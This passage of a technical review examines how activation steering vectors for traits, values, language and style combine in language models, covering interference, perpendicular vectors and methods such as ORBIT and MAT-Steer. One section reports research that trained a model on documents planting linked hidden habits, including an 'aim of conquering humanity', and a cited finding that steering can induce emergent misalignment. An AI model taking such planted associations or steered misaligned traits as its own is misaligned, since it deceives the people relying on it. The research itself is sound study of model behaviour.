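Even at the lower strength, the effects don't always add. The pair comes from an experiment that *PERSONA* presents as proof of independence. It holds the outgoing vector at 1.0 and varies the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. The extraversion score moves by at most 1.2 points, so the compassionate vector hardly disturbs extraversion. The effect in the other direction looks quite different when one compares it with the paper's single-vector results:

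| Strength of the compassionate vector | Agreeableness without the outgoing vector | Agreeableness with it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |

Reversing the compassionate vector lowers agreeableness by 19.0 points on its own (from 90.8 to 71.8), but by only 5.7 points when the outgoing vector is present (from 91.0 to 85.3). The difference between these drops, 13.3 points, is the interaction. Unless the two sets of runs used different questions, the outgoing vector cancelled about 70% of the compassionate vector's effect. At a strength of 1 the interaction is only 0.1 points, but agreeableness starts above 90 and has almost no room to rise, so testing only in that direction would have missed the interference.

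### A language and a shorter reply

Two vectors might interfere less if they control very different things. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector that makes a model's replies concise with one that makes it answer English prompts in another language. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion). They derived the concision vector from 540 pairs of prompts, with and without an instruction such as "Be concise", and used a separate language vector for each of nine target languages.

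Each vector had length 1 and was added at a layer and strength that had worked well for it alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the language vector was added at layer 6 with a strength of 4, and the concision vector at layer 14 with a strength of 6.

The score is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of replies in the target language, the reduction in length, and the relevance of the reply. The baseline was an ordinary prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. The two vectors together mostly scored below this baseline, and their scores varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, while Qwen2.5-14B scored well in most languages. Combinations that included a refusal-related vector scored higher than prompting on average in all four models.

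One published success shows how generous the scoring can be. Llama-3.1-8B was asked in English how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. It gave a one-line answer in German that contains grammatical errors ("Kein Infektion", "Kein Krankheit") and never mentions herd immunity.

The comparison with prompting answers a practical question, which is whether a developer should bother with vectors here. It doesn't test whether the effects add, which would require each vector alone on the same three measures. Kang and colleagues do report scores for single vectors, but these are harmonic means of only two numbers. Suppose that the language vector alone gets 0.9 for language and 0.9 for relevance, a score of 0.9. The concision vector alone gets 0.5 for shortening and 0.9 for relevance, a score of 0.64. If both effects survive intact, the joint score is

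3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.71

A reader who compares this with the language vector's 0.9 would see a loss, although nothing has interfered with anything.

Counting length in tokens can create another false loss. Suppose the unsteered English reply has 300 tokens and the concision vector cuts it to 120, a reduction of 0.6. The same short reply in a language that needs 1.5 times as many tokens has 180, a reduction of 0.4. The language vector alone would produce 450 tokens, which the measure counts as a reduction of 0. The interaction is then 0.4 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = −0.2, even though the two effects on length multiply exactly and would add on a logarithmic scale. The same penalty applies to the prompt baseline, so token counts don't explain why steering did worse than prompting.

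### The conjecture about perpendicular vectors

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may have to be roughly perpendicular to combine well. The language and refusal-related vectors, which were almost exactly perpendicular, did better against their baseline than the language and concision vectors, which overlapped slightly in late layers, did against theirs. But this compares only two pairs, which also differ in their prompts, their measures and how well the prompt baseline did.

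The vectors that overlap also come from much later layers than the vectors that were added. The language vectors were added about a fifth of the way through each network, and the concision vector a little before the middle. Kang and colleagues suspect that the late overlap partly reflects length, because it is larger for languages that need more tokens.

Each cosine also compares two vectors from the same layer, but the study added them to the model at different layers. By the time the concision vector is added, several layers have already processed the language vector. The study doesn't measure the relevant angle, which is between the concision vector and the change that the language vector has caused by that point.

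Comparing languages within one model is a better test because the model, the behaviour vector and the prompts stay the same. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues report that languages with larger losses tended to have cosines further from zero. In Qwen2.5-32B, one combination fell below language steering alone only for German and Russian, the two languages with the highest late-layer cosines. Nine languages form 36 pairs, so the probability of this exact match by chance would be 1 in 36 if the model and combination had been fixed beforehand. But the example was picked from several models and combinations, and it again relies on late layers. Kang and colleagues describe the relationship as imperfect and give no correlation for it.

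The same study contains evidence that cosine can mislead. In early layers, the vectors for different languages have cosines of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 with one another, yet each vector still produces its own language. Language steering also works best in these layers. Evidently, a small difference in direction can have a large effect on the output. A cosine near zero is not very informative either, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016.

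Larger sets of traits don't support a simple rule. Among the 171 pairs in Qwen3-8B, the dominant pairs had the average cosine closest to zero, and each of them lost a trait. The constructive pairs overlapped slightly and the destructive pairs overlapped most. The individual cosines could vary widely, since an average of −0.02 might come from a mixture of strongly positive and strongly negative values. Zeng and colleagues call cosine useful but insufficient.

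In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Within a pair of behaviours, the side effect also depended on which one was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

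Two vectors with a cosine near zero can still interfere, because the later layers don't respond linearly. The constructive pairs also suggest that vectors can combine well without a cosine near zero. A large overlap is still a good reason to expect side effects and to lower the strengths.

### Agreement and differences in set-up

| Study | Vectors at once | Where they go in | Choice of strength | Joint result compared with |
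|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weij and colleagues | 5 | One layer, or five neighbouring layers | Tuned alone, equal, or one shared value | Each vector alone |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2 | Layer 20 | 2.5 for every vector | Each vector's highest score alone |
| Kang and colleagues | 2 or 3 | An early layer for language, a later one for behaviours | Tuned alone | A prompt |

All three studies found combinations that worked and combinations that didn't, and in none of them did success alone guarantee success together.

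The number of vectors probably explains some of the poor results from 2024, since five vectors can interact in many more ways than two. The 2024 results come from two-choice questions, so they may overstate how well steering at separate layers would work for free-text answers.

Some pairs of traits also overlap more than others. A text's language and length are fairly separate, whereas anger and sarcasm both have to show in its tone. For some pairs, the sum may not be the best vector for producing both traits. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made joint vectors directly from characters who scored high on two personality traits. These joint vectors had length 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors was an average distance of 0.38 from the joint vector. For unrelated traits, the distance was 0.77. They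 didn't test whether the sum steers worse than the joint vector.

Strength is the easiest of these differences to test. The merged sums of 2024 and the language experiments reused strengths that had worked for single vectors, and the experiment on 171 pairs used the highest strength in its range. None searched for the best strengths for each combination, although lower strengths should reduce interference more than they reduce the separate effects. Rerunning the 40 destructive pairs at a strength of 1.0 per vector, and comparing them with each vector alone and with each vector plus a random one of equal length, would show how many pairs fail because of their traits rather than the strength.

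## Adding directions for values and personality traits

Some pairs of traits can't both appear in a reply, however well their vectors work. A sentence can't be both blunt and tactful about the same point, so a developer who adds vectors for bluntness and tact will lose at least one of the traits. Honesty and kindness are compatible, because a person can give bad news truthfully and gently. If adding vectors for honesty and kindness makes a model kind but evasive, the problem is in the steering rather than the choice of traits.

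Developers would like to control each trait separately. The LessWrong post *Persona cartography charting language model personality* describes this aim as "many independent dials" for a model's persona. Its method edits the model's weights instead of adding steering vectors, but people who add vectors have much the same aim.

### Asking for both traits in a prompt

An experimenter can check whether two traits conflict or the steering is faulty by prompting the unsteered model to show both traits. The questions and grader should be the same as in the steered runs.

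| Prompt for both traits | Both vectors added | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both appear | Both appear | Nothing failed |
| Both appear | A trait is missing | The steering failed |
| A trait is missing | A trait is missing | The goals conflict, or the model can't or won't combine them |
| A trait is missing | Both appear | The prompt was poor |

If a prompt produces even one reply with both traits, the goals are compatible on that question. A failed prompt is weaker evidence that they conflict, because the failure may only reflect the model's training. If the prompt succeeds and the vectors fail, we can use the four-run interaction formula to separate interference from ordinary side effects.

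We can also rule out a conflict between target traits if another steering method produces them together. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. Without this step, the model reaches its target combination of traits much less often. Since the model can reach the same targets with better vectors, a conflict between the traits can't explain the drop.

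When a prompt is combined with steering vectors, the prompt should also be tested without them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently override steering vectors, so a run with both could succeed because of the prompt alone.

### Perpendicular directions for the Big Five

Psychologists most often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made a direction for each trait in two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Mistral. They steered with one direction at a time and had GPT-4o-mini grade the models' interview answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits.

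The original directions overlapped substantially, so Bhandari and colleagues made all five perpendicular, using a method that doesn't depend on the order of the directions, and steered again. Each cell below is Llama's score with the vector added minus its score with the vector reversed, so the largest possible effect is 4.

| Vector | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Openness |
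|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 3.25 | −3.13 | −1.63 | −2.50 | −1.38 |
| Agreeableness | −3.11 | 3.67 | 2.44 | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Extraversion | −2.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 | −0.38 | 1.88 |
| Conscientiousness | −2.00 | 2.56 | −1.11 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| Openness | −3.00 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 2.90 |

With the overlap between the vectors fully removed, the average effect on the intended trait was 3.14 and the average size of a side effect was 2.18. With the overlap only partly removed, leaving cosines of up to 0.53, the averages were 2.97 and 2.27, so removing the rest hardly reduced the side effects. The side effects are also asymmetric, since the openness vector raises extraversion by 3.00 but the extraversion vector raises openness by only 1.88.

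These are side effects of single vectors, not interference between vectors, but they could still cancel the intended change in a trait. If the effects in the table add, steering with openness and neuroticism together raises neuroticism by only 3.25 − 3.00 = 0.25, even though a person can be both curious and anxious.

The openness and agreeableness vectors raise all four of the more desirable traits and lower neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues interpret such changes as movement along a broad social axis. Part of the pattern may instead come from the grader, because a grader that gives pleasant replies better marks on everything would produce similar changes. The table also leaves out the unsteered scores, so some of the differences could come from reversed vectors that damaged the text.

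Replies steered with perpendicular vectors were less fluent. In Llama, replies steered towards openness scored about 4.4 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 5.0 in the earlier paper *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, by Bhandari, Fay and colleagues. But fluency fell about as much when only part of the overlap was removed, so some other difference between the two papers may explain the drop.

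A procedure that handled the directions one after another did worse. In Llama, adding the resulting conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.00. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the steps. However, their diagnostics list a direction that kept −1.00 of its original signal, which means it was exactly reversed. Standard software for this calculation can flip a vector's sign, so part of the failure may be an easily corrected sign error.

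### Behaviours that the model has learned together

Side effects can remain after the overlap between directions is removed if the model associates two behaviours with the same kind of character. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such associations by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about made-up characters, each with two unrelated habits. Ducky, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the model showed almost none of the habits when questioned.

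Hahm and colleagues then made a difference-in-means vector for one habit and measured how often steering with it brought out the other. They repeated the test after removing the second habit's direction u (rescaled to length 1) from the vector v:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

| Character | Steered towards | Habit measured | With v | With v′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Love of owls | Love of acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
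| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aim of conquering humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The second habit appeared about as often with v′ as with v. These are the highest rates from a search over layers and strengths, and the effect occurred only within limited ranges of both. Each habit had ten questions, so a difference of ten points is probably a single answer. The same kind of steering never brought out the second habit in a model that hadn't seen the documents, so the link came from training.

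A vector for owls may work partly by making the model behave like Acaciawl. If so, later layers can introduce acacia trees even without a tree direction. Making two vectors perpendicular at one layer doesn't remove what the model has learned about who has which traits.

This also limits the prompt control. When Hahm and colleagues asked for the first habit in a prompt, the second appeared in 45–56% of replies, but in none from the model without the documents. A prompt asking for both Ducky's style and warm support for friendships might fail for the same reason. A person could easily write a reply with both, so the failure would come from the model's associations, not from a conflict between the goals.

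Associations can also form a chain. Other documents linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of test replies, although no document mentioned the style and whisky together. If honesty, caution and formality often belong to the same characters in ordinary text, adding one trait's vector could also strengthen the others in this way. We can't tell from the planted examples how often that happens. In models without planted associations, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that a vector built from one narrow behaviour can shift unrelated behaviours too.

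### Vectors made for two traits at once

If traits come in bundles, a joint vector like those of Zai and colleagues may suit a pair of traits better than a sum does. Their traits are eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. (The theory has little support in current psychology, and the study uses it only as a set of labels.)

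For each of more than 2,100 fictional characters, a language model played the role and filled in a questionnaire. A joint vector is the average activation for the ten characters with the highest combined score minus the average for the ten with the lowest. Zai and colleagues then found the weights that bring the two single-trait vectors closest to it:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The residual r is the part of the joint vector that no weighted sum of the other two vectors can reproduce. All three vectors have length 1 and r is perpendicular to the fitted sum, so the cosine between the sum and the joint vector is √(1 − ‖r‖²). The table applies this formula to the average lengths of r.

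| Model | Length of r, matching traits | Cosine | Length of r, unrelated traits | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The best sum usually points close to the joint vector. Gemma's very high cosine is weaker evidence of this than it appears, since sums of unrelated traits get nearly as close. One pair, introverted sensing with extroverted intuition, did poorly in all three models, with an r of 0.60 to 0.68.

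However, the best weights are often unequal. For introverted thinking with extroverted intuition in Llama, they are 0.93 and 0.25. These weights and the length of r imply that adding the two vectors at equal strength gives a direction almost 40 degrees from the joint vector (a cosine of about 0.78, compared with 0.93 for the best sum).

The joint vector is still an imperfect target. If one trait's score varies more between characters than the other's, it will dominate the combined score and therefore the joint vector. Each joint vector also comes from only 20 characters, and another 20 would give a somewhat different one. The distance between two such joint vectors for the same pair of traits would be a fairer standard than zero.

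Zai and colleagues steered Llama with the joint vector for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, and both scores changed. But the scores came from the steered model's questionnaire answers about itself, which may not match how it writes. There was also little room to raise scores with any single vector. None raised its score by more than 10.8 points out of 100 in any model, and most of the measured control came from lowering scores.

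### The case for personality algebra

*PERSONA* argues that personality vectors are roughly perpendicular and that developers can scale, add and subtract them with predictable results. It makes ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion.

Its best-known result is a score of 9.60 on PersonalityBench, a set of questions about everyday situations, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. Each score is the sum of two grades out of 5, one for each end of a trait, averaged over the five traits. The comparison shows that single vectors can work very well, but it doesn't test adding them. Prompts with trait descriptions written by a language model scored 9.43, so prompting is a strong competitor here too.

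The tests of vector arithmetic use a standard personality questionnaire, rewritten as scenarios so that a judge can grade how the model behaves. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors gave high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector alone. But those two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so this is much like adding a larger multiple of the outgoing vector. All three tests check only the direction in which scores move, so a pair of vectors that produced half of the expected joint effect could still pass.

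In the *PERSONA* experiment that varied the compassionate vector while holding the outgoing one fixed, each unit of strength changed agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. The results were similar at five neighbouring layers. But the outgoing vector also seemed to weaken the reversed compassionate vector, and results from one pair of vectors can't support a claim about ten, especially since Bhandari and colleagues found large side effects for agreeableness in other models.

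In the most practical test, the model reads the conversation before each reply and picks a strength from −2 to 2 for each of the five traits. It then adds up the vectors whose strengths exceed 0.5 in absolute value. In 800 scenarios, a judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones 73–91% of the time, depending on the model. But the steered model also has an extra step in which it decides which traits suit the situation. Writing the chosen traits into the unsteered model's prompt would show how much of the gain comes from that step, and whether adding the vectors loses any traits that the model can combine when prompted.

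Blending also seems to work when the vectors represent complementary roles. *BILLY* (2026) merges several persona vectors for creative tasks and outperforms both a single prompted model and a group of models working together. Such roles have compatible goals, so the result is weak evidence that blending works for conflicting traits. A creativity benchmark might also give a high score to a reply in which one of the roles was missing.

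### Values arranged in a circle

Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values predicts which pairs of values should combine. It arranges values on a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence (concern for people close to us) and universalism (concern for everyone) support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors have the same arrangement. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the predicted cosine for two values k steps apart is

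cos(18° × k)

The predicted cosine similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for direct opposites. If real vectors matched these predictions exactly and had equal lengths, two opposite vectors would cancel when added.

The measured cosines fit the circle, but only loosely. For difference-in-means vectors in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before instruction tuning, they correlated at .48 with the predicted cosines, so the circle accounts for about 23% of their variation. In the instruction-tuned version, the correlation was .25 and the circle accounts for about 6%. Vectors found by optimisation steered towards their own values about as well but showed no significant fit to the circle. Two equally effective vectors for a value may therefore affect other values differently.

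Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 value vectors before computing the cosines, so the cosines also describe slightly different vectors from the ones a developer would add. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Two values can therefore look like opposites in the analysis even though their original vectors mostly reinforce each other.

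The same caution applies to the effects on behaviour. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value at a time and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the others. For the vectors that fitted the circle best, compatible values rose and opposing ones fell, but only after the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average response. Suppose a benevolence vector raises universalism by 12 points and achievement by 2, with an average effect of 7. Subtracting that average gives +5 for universalism and −5 for achievement, although both values rose.

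### Steering towards two values together

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, did add vectors for two Schwartz values at once. They used 1,501 requests for advice in which values pull in different directions, and the value profiles of 152 people from a national survey. For each person and request, they scored every value as

s = (importance to the person) × (relevance to the request)

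They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with the vectors for the two highest-scoring values. A language model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The first column of results is the average rank correlation between those ratings and the person's priorities.

| Condition | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | .131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt naming the two values | .372 | 3.81 |
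| Both vectors | .336 | 3.46 |
| Prompt and both vectors | .478 | 3.16 |

The prompt matched people's values slightly better than the vectors did and harmed the reasoning less. The prompt isn't quite a fair control, because it could also include relevant values that the person cares little about. Prompting and steering together worked better than either alone, so the prompt didn't simply override the vectors here.

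Combining the two methods still gains less than the sum of their separate gains. The interaction is .478 − .372 − .336 + .131 = −.099, so about a fifth of the expected gain is missing. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh replaced the vectors with small trained additions to the model's weights, the same calculation gave −.096. The shortfall may therefore come from the measure, or from two methods pushing towards the same values, rather than from steering vectors.

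We can't tell from this experiment whether the two vectors interfere with each other, because it has no results for either vector alone. A reply that expresses only one of the two values could also score fairly well, since the measure compares rankings of all the relevant values. The two target values are also usually ones the person cares about, and under Schwartz's theory such values are more often neighbours than opposites. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say that values in tension might partly cancel, and leave this for later work. They stopped at two vectors because adding more tended to weaken each one and made incoherent replies more likely.

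No published experiment seems to have added the vectors for two opposed Schwartz values and compared the result with the effect of each vector alone. This test would best show whether value vectors act independently.

### Values show when they conflict

Experiments with style traits only partly predict what would happen with values. A humorous or formal style can appear in almost any reply, so nearly every prompt can be used to test it. The honest answer to a question is usually also the kind one, and many questions involve neither honesty nor kindness. Chat models also tend to have the approved values already. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards being respectful, its average score for respectfulness fell by 1.6 points, while steering it towards exaggeration raised its exaggeration score by 42 points.

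Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from real conversations and found a tension between values in 25% of those that asked for personal advice. Suppose that adding honesty and kindness vectors makes a model show both values when they agree, but only one when they conflict. The pair would succeed on 75% of requests for personal advice and look fairly reliable, but it would fail in the cases where the developer most needed both values.

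When values conflict, their vectors can add successfully and still mostly cancel each other. Suppose a user asks whether a weak novel is ready for publishers, and the unsteered model is equally likely to say yes or no. An honesty vector raises the log-odds of a truthful "no" by 1.5, and a kindness vector lowers them by 1.0. If the effects add, using both vectors raises the log-odds by 0.5, which increases the probability of a truthful answer from 50% to 62%. The developer can change this trade-off between honesty and kindness by adjusting the strength of each vector.

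A yes-or-no test can't show whether the model would give the better answer, which is to say that the novel isn't ready, praise the dialogue and suggest what to fix. To find out whether steering can produce that answer, an experimenter has to grade free-text replies separately for truthfulness and consideration, and check that a prompt asking for both produces such a reply.

The grader must also judge the content of a response, not just its wording. With a kindness vector, the model might add sympathetic phrases without changing its advice, and with an honesty vector, it might talk about being frank while still avoiding the bad news. Both could count as successes if the grader rates only how strongly the text expresses a value.

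## Alternatives to plain addition

If two steering vectors interfere, a developer can make them perpendicular, add them at separate layers or change their strengths. More elaborate methods replace the plain sum with rotations, learned gates or trained tokens in the prompt. Most of these methods outperform plain addition in the papers that introduce them, but those papers often compare them with weak plain sums.

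### Four ways to combine the same vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared the simplest remedies. They made difference-in-means vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as emojis, rhetorical questions and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector alone, they looked for the layer (16 or 20) and the strength that brought out the trait most while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then combined two vectors in four ways:

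- Orthogonalising removes from the second vector its component along the first, then adds both at their tuned strengths.
- Separate layers means adding each vector at its own tuned layer and strength. If both have the same layer, the second moves down by one.
- The tuned mean is (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2, added at one layer.
- The unit-norm mean rescales both vectors to length 1, averages them and multiplies the average by one shared strength.

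A language model graded the replies from 0 to 100 for each trait and for coherence.

| Method | Qwen, average trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, average trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit-norm mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
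| Unit-norm mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Vectors used alone scored an average of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama, so adding a second vector lowered scores by 20 to 40 points in Qwen and 16 to 26 in Llama. The comparison omits an unsteered run and each vector's effect on the other's trait, so these losses include side effects as well as interference.

The averages also understate how much the methods differ, because the orthogonalised version and the tuned mean are both identical to separate layers when two traits have different tuned layers. In Llama, the tuned mean's coherence is on average 17 points higher than that of separate layers. If half of the pairs shared a layer, the gap on those pairs would be about 35 points.

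The unit-norm mean gives the most coherent text, probably because it steers less. Its strength is twice the average vector length at that layer, so when two vectors are combined, each contributes one average length. For a typical vector, this equals a strength of 1, near the bottom of the 1 to 5 range where Subbiah and colleagues began their search for single vectors. This was evidently enough in Qwen at layer 20, where the method had the highest trait score and still passed the coherence threshold.

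### Four traits and a shrinking dose

Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors while the models wrote emails and summaries, with each trait scored from −2 to 2. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below. Conflicting goals are unlikely to be the main reason, because the preferences in each set are meant to go together, such as an inquisitive style, long sentences, emojis and conditional expressions. But some vectors had already lost much of their effect on these tasks when used alone, so combining them doesn't fully explain the low scores.

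For the unit-norm mean, part of the decline is built in. With n perpendicular vectors and a fixed strength α, the push along each one is

α/n

Going from two traits to four halves each vector's strength. A typical vector then has a strength of 0.5, the lowest value allowed in the search for single vectors. The length of the mean, α/√n, falls by 29%, which may be why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added traits. They suggest raising α for larger sets. Multiplying α by n/2 would keep each vector at the strength it had in a pair, but the total length would then grow with √n, as in a plain sum.

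Orthogonalising deals with overlap, but its result depends on the order of the vectors, as in GEMS. For example, if the concise and expert vectors both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.45, plain addition gives a push of 0.55 along each. Orthogonalising with the concise vector first leaves that vector unchanged, which raises the push along it to 1 but lowers the push along the expert vector to 0.35. Reversing the order would swap these two values.

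In Llama, the first trait scored 63.9 with orthogonalised vectors and the second 49.0. The traits that came first were probably easier to steer towards, since the first trait also led by 10 to 13 points with the unit-norm mean, which treats both vectors alike regardless of order.

Subbiah and colleagues got poor coherence from adding vectors at separate layers, although van der Weij and colleagues favoured this method, as did the Llama results of Wicaksana and colleagues. In those two studies, the averages it was compared with mostly diluted each vector. Subbiah and colleagues added each vector at full strength, only one or four layers apart. Using separate layers doesn't reduce the total amount of steering, which seems to have been too high in their study.

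### Fitting the strengths to a task

A developer can keep the plain sum and search for a better strength for each vector. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) does this with a small set of ready-made vectors, which represent fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness for safety tasks, and the Big Five personality traits for reasoning tasks. The search uses 12 examples of the task, some of which the unsteered model gets right and some wrong. It rewards strengths that make the correct answer more probable on the examples the model got wrong, and heavily penalises any that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

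In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a coding test rose from 59.1% to 72.3%, compared with 67.0% for the best single vector. On a social bias test, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.0%, while the best single vector lowered it to 67.0%. The single-vector baseline was tested at only four strengths, so some of the advantage may come from a finer search. The method requires a new search for every task and slightly reduces general ability. Accuracy on grammar tests fell by 2.4 points on average.

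The fitted weights can be hard to interpret. On the bias test, the best combination put a lower weight on fairness and relied most on honesty, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that the safety directions are entangled. When vectors overlap, even the sign of a weight may not show which way the activation moves along that vector. Suppose the honesty and fairness vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, with weights of 1 and −0.3. The push along the fairness vector is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the activation moves towards fairness even though the fairness weight is negative. With 12 examples, some of the weights may also be noise.

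The search improves accuracy on a task and doesn't require any of the named traits to appear in the text. A developer who wants a model to be both honest and kind could use the same search, but would have to score each reply for both traits.

### Rotation towards a weighted sum

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, addresses two problems with plain sums: the longest vector dominates, and the stream grows. It starts with a subspace that contains all the trait vectors, plus one more direction per trait along which that trait's example pairs differ most. At each new token, it measures how far the activation h points against each trait:

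g_k = max(0, −h · v̂_k)

Here v̂_k is the vector for trait k rescaled to length 1. The gate g_k is zero if the activation already points towards the trait. ORBIT then forms a target direction t and turns the part of h inside the subspace to face it:

t = Σ g_k v̂_k, rescaled to length 1

h′ = h_⊥ + ‖h_in‖ t

where h_in is the part of h inside the subspace and h_⊥ is the rest. Suppose that two trait vectors are perpendicular and h_in is (−3, −4). The gates are 3 and 4, t is (0.6, 0.8), and the length of h_in is 5. The new part is (3, 4), so an activation that pointed away from both traits now points towards both, with no change in length. ORBIT does this twice in every layer, before the attention block and before the MLP.

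The target is still a weighted sum of the trait vectors, so the rotation doesn't remove the overlap between them. With equal gates, the target would have a cosine of 0.71 with each of two perpendicular vectors, but for the concise and expert vectors the cosine is only 0.52. Steering Llama-3.2-3B towards both traits raised the concise score from 5.75 to 6.38 out of 10 and the expert score from 7.50 to 7.69. Simpler ways of combining rotations did almost as well.

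A rotation also has little to work with when h_in is short. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore offer an optional boost after the rotation:

boost = α Σ g_k δ_k

δ_k is defined as the trait's average difference projected onto a plane that already contains it. The projection therefore changes nothing, and δ_k is the original difference-in-means vector, so the boost is plain addition of these vectors with gates.

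Most of the improvement seems to come from this boost. Ghasemi and colleagues tested pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, varying the strength of the boost and, for comparison, of a plain sum. With the plain sum at strength zero, the model is unsteered and has an average trait score of 2.13 out of 10.

| Setting | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| Rotation only | 2.43 | 86.2 |
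| Rotation and normal boost | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| Rotation and double boost | 4.12 | 56.6 |

Rotation alone gives 0.30 of the total gain of 1.38, about a fifth. Doubling the boost brings back the trade-off between trait expression and coherence.

ORBIT beat the plain sum in 16 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of traits. The lead was largest for traits that chat models resist. On pairs drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.76 without steering, 2.50 with the plain sum and 4.03 with ORBIT. On pairs of conversational tones, the corresponding scores were 5.06, 5.72 and 5.94. The plain sum was applied at one layer and ORBIT at every layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the rotation, the gates and the number of layers.

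The scores for different numbers of traits aren't comparable. Ghasemi and colleagues tested all combinations of five tones, so every tone counts equally in each average, and the unsteered score should be the same for one, two or three tones. But in Llama-3.2-3B the unsteered scores were 3.80, 5.06 and 5.22, respectively. The grader's score for a tone evidently depends on which other tones are on its list.

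The claim that ORBIT works with five traits at once is hard to assess because there is no unsteered score for four or five tones. In Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, ahead of the plain sum at 4.64 and 4.58. But the same model scored 5.16 on three tones without any steering, so possibly neither method did better than no steering on the larger sets.

### Learned gates for each token

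Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learn both the vectors and the gates from examples. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes the attention output a at one layer:

a′ = a + Σ G_k(a) θ_k

G_k(a) = σ(w_k · a + b_k)

Here θ_k is the steering vector for attribute k, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The gate G_k is therefore a small classifier that sets how much of the vector to add at each token. A final step restores the original length of a.

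Training adjusts the vectors and gates together so that steered activations from bad responses have the same overall distribution as activations from good ones. Three penalties address interference. The first keeps the gates closed on responses that are already good. The second, a sparsity penalty, keeps most gates closed on bad ones. The third is the sum of the squared cosines between the vectors, which pushes them towards being perpendicular.

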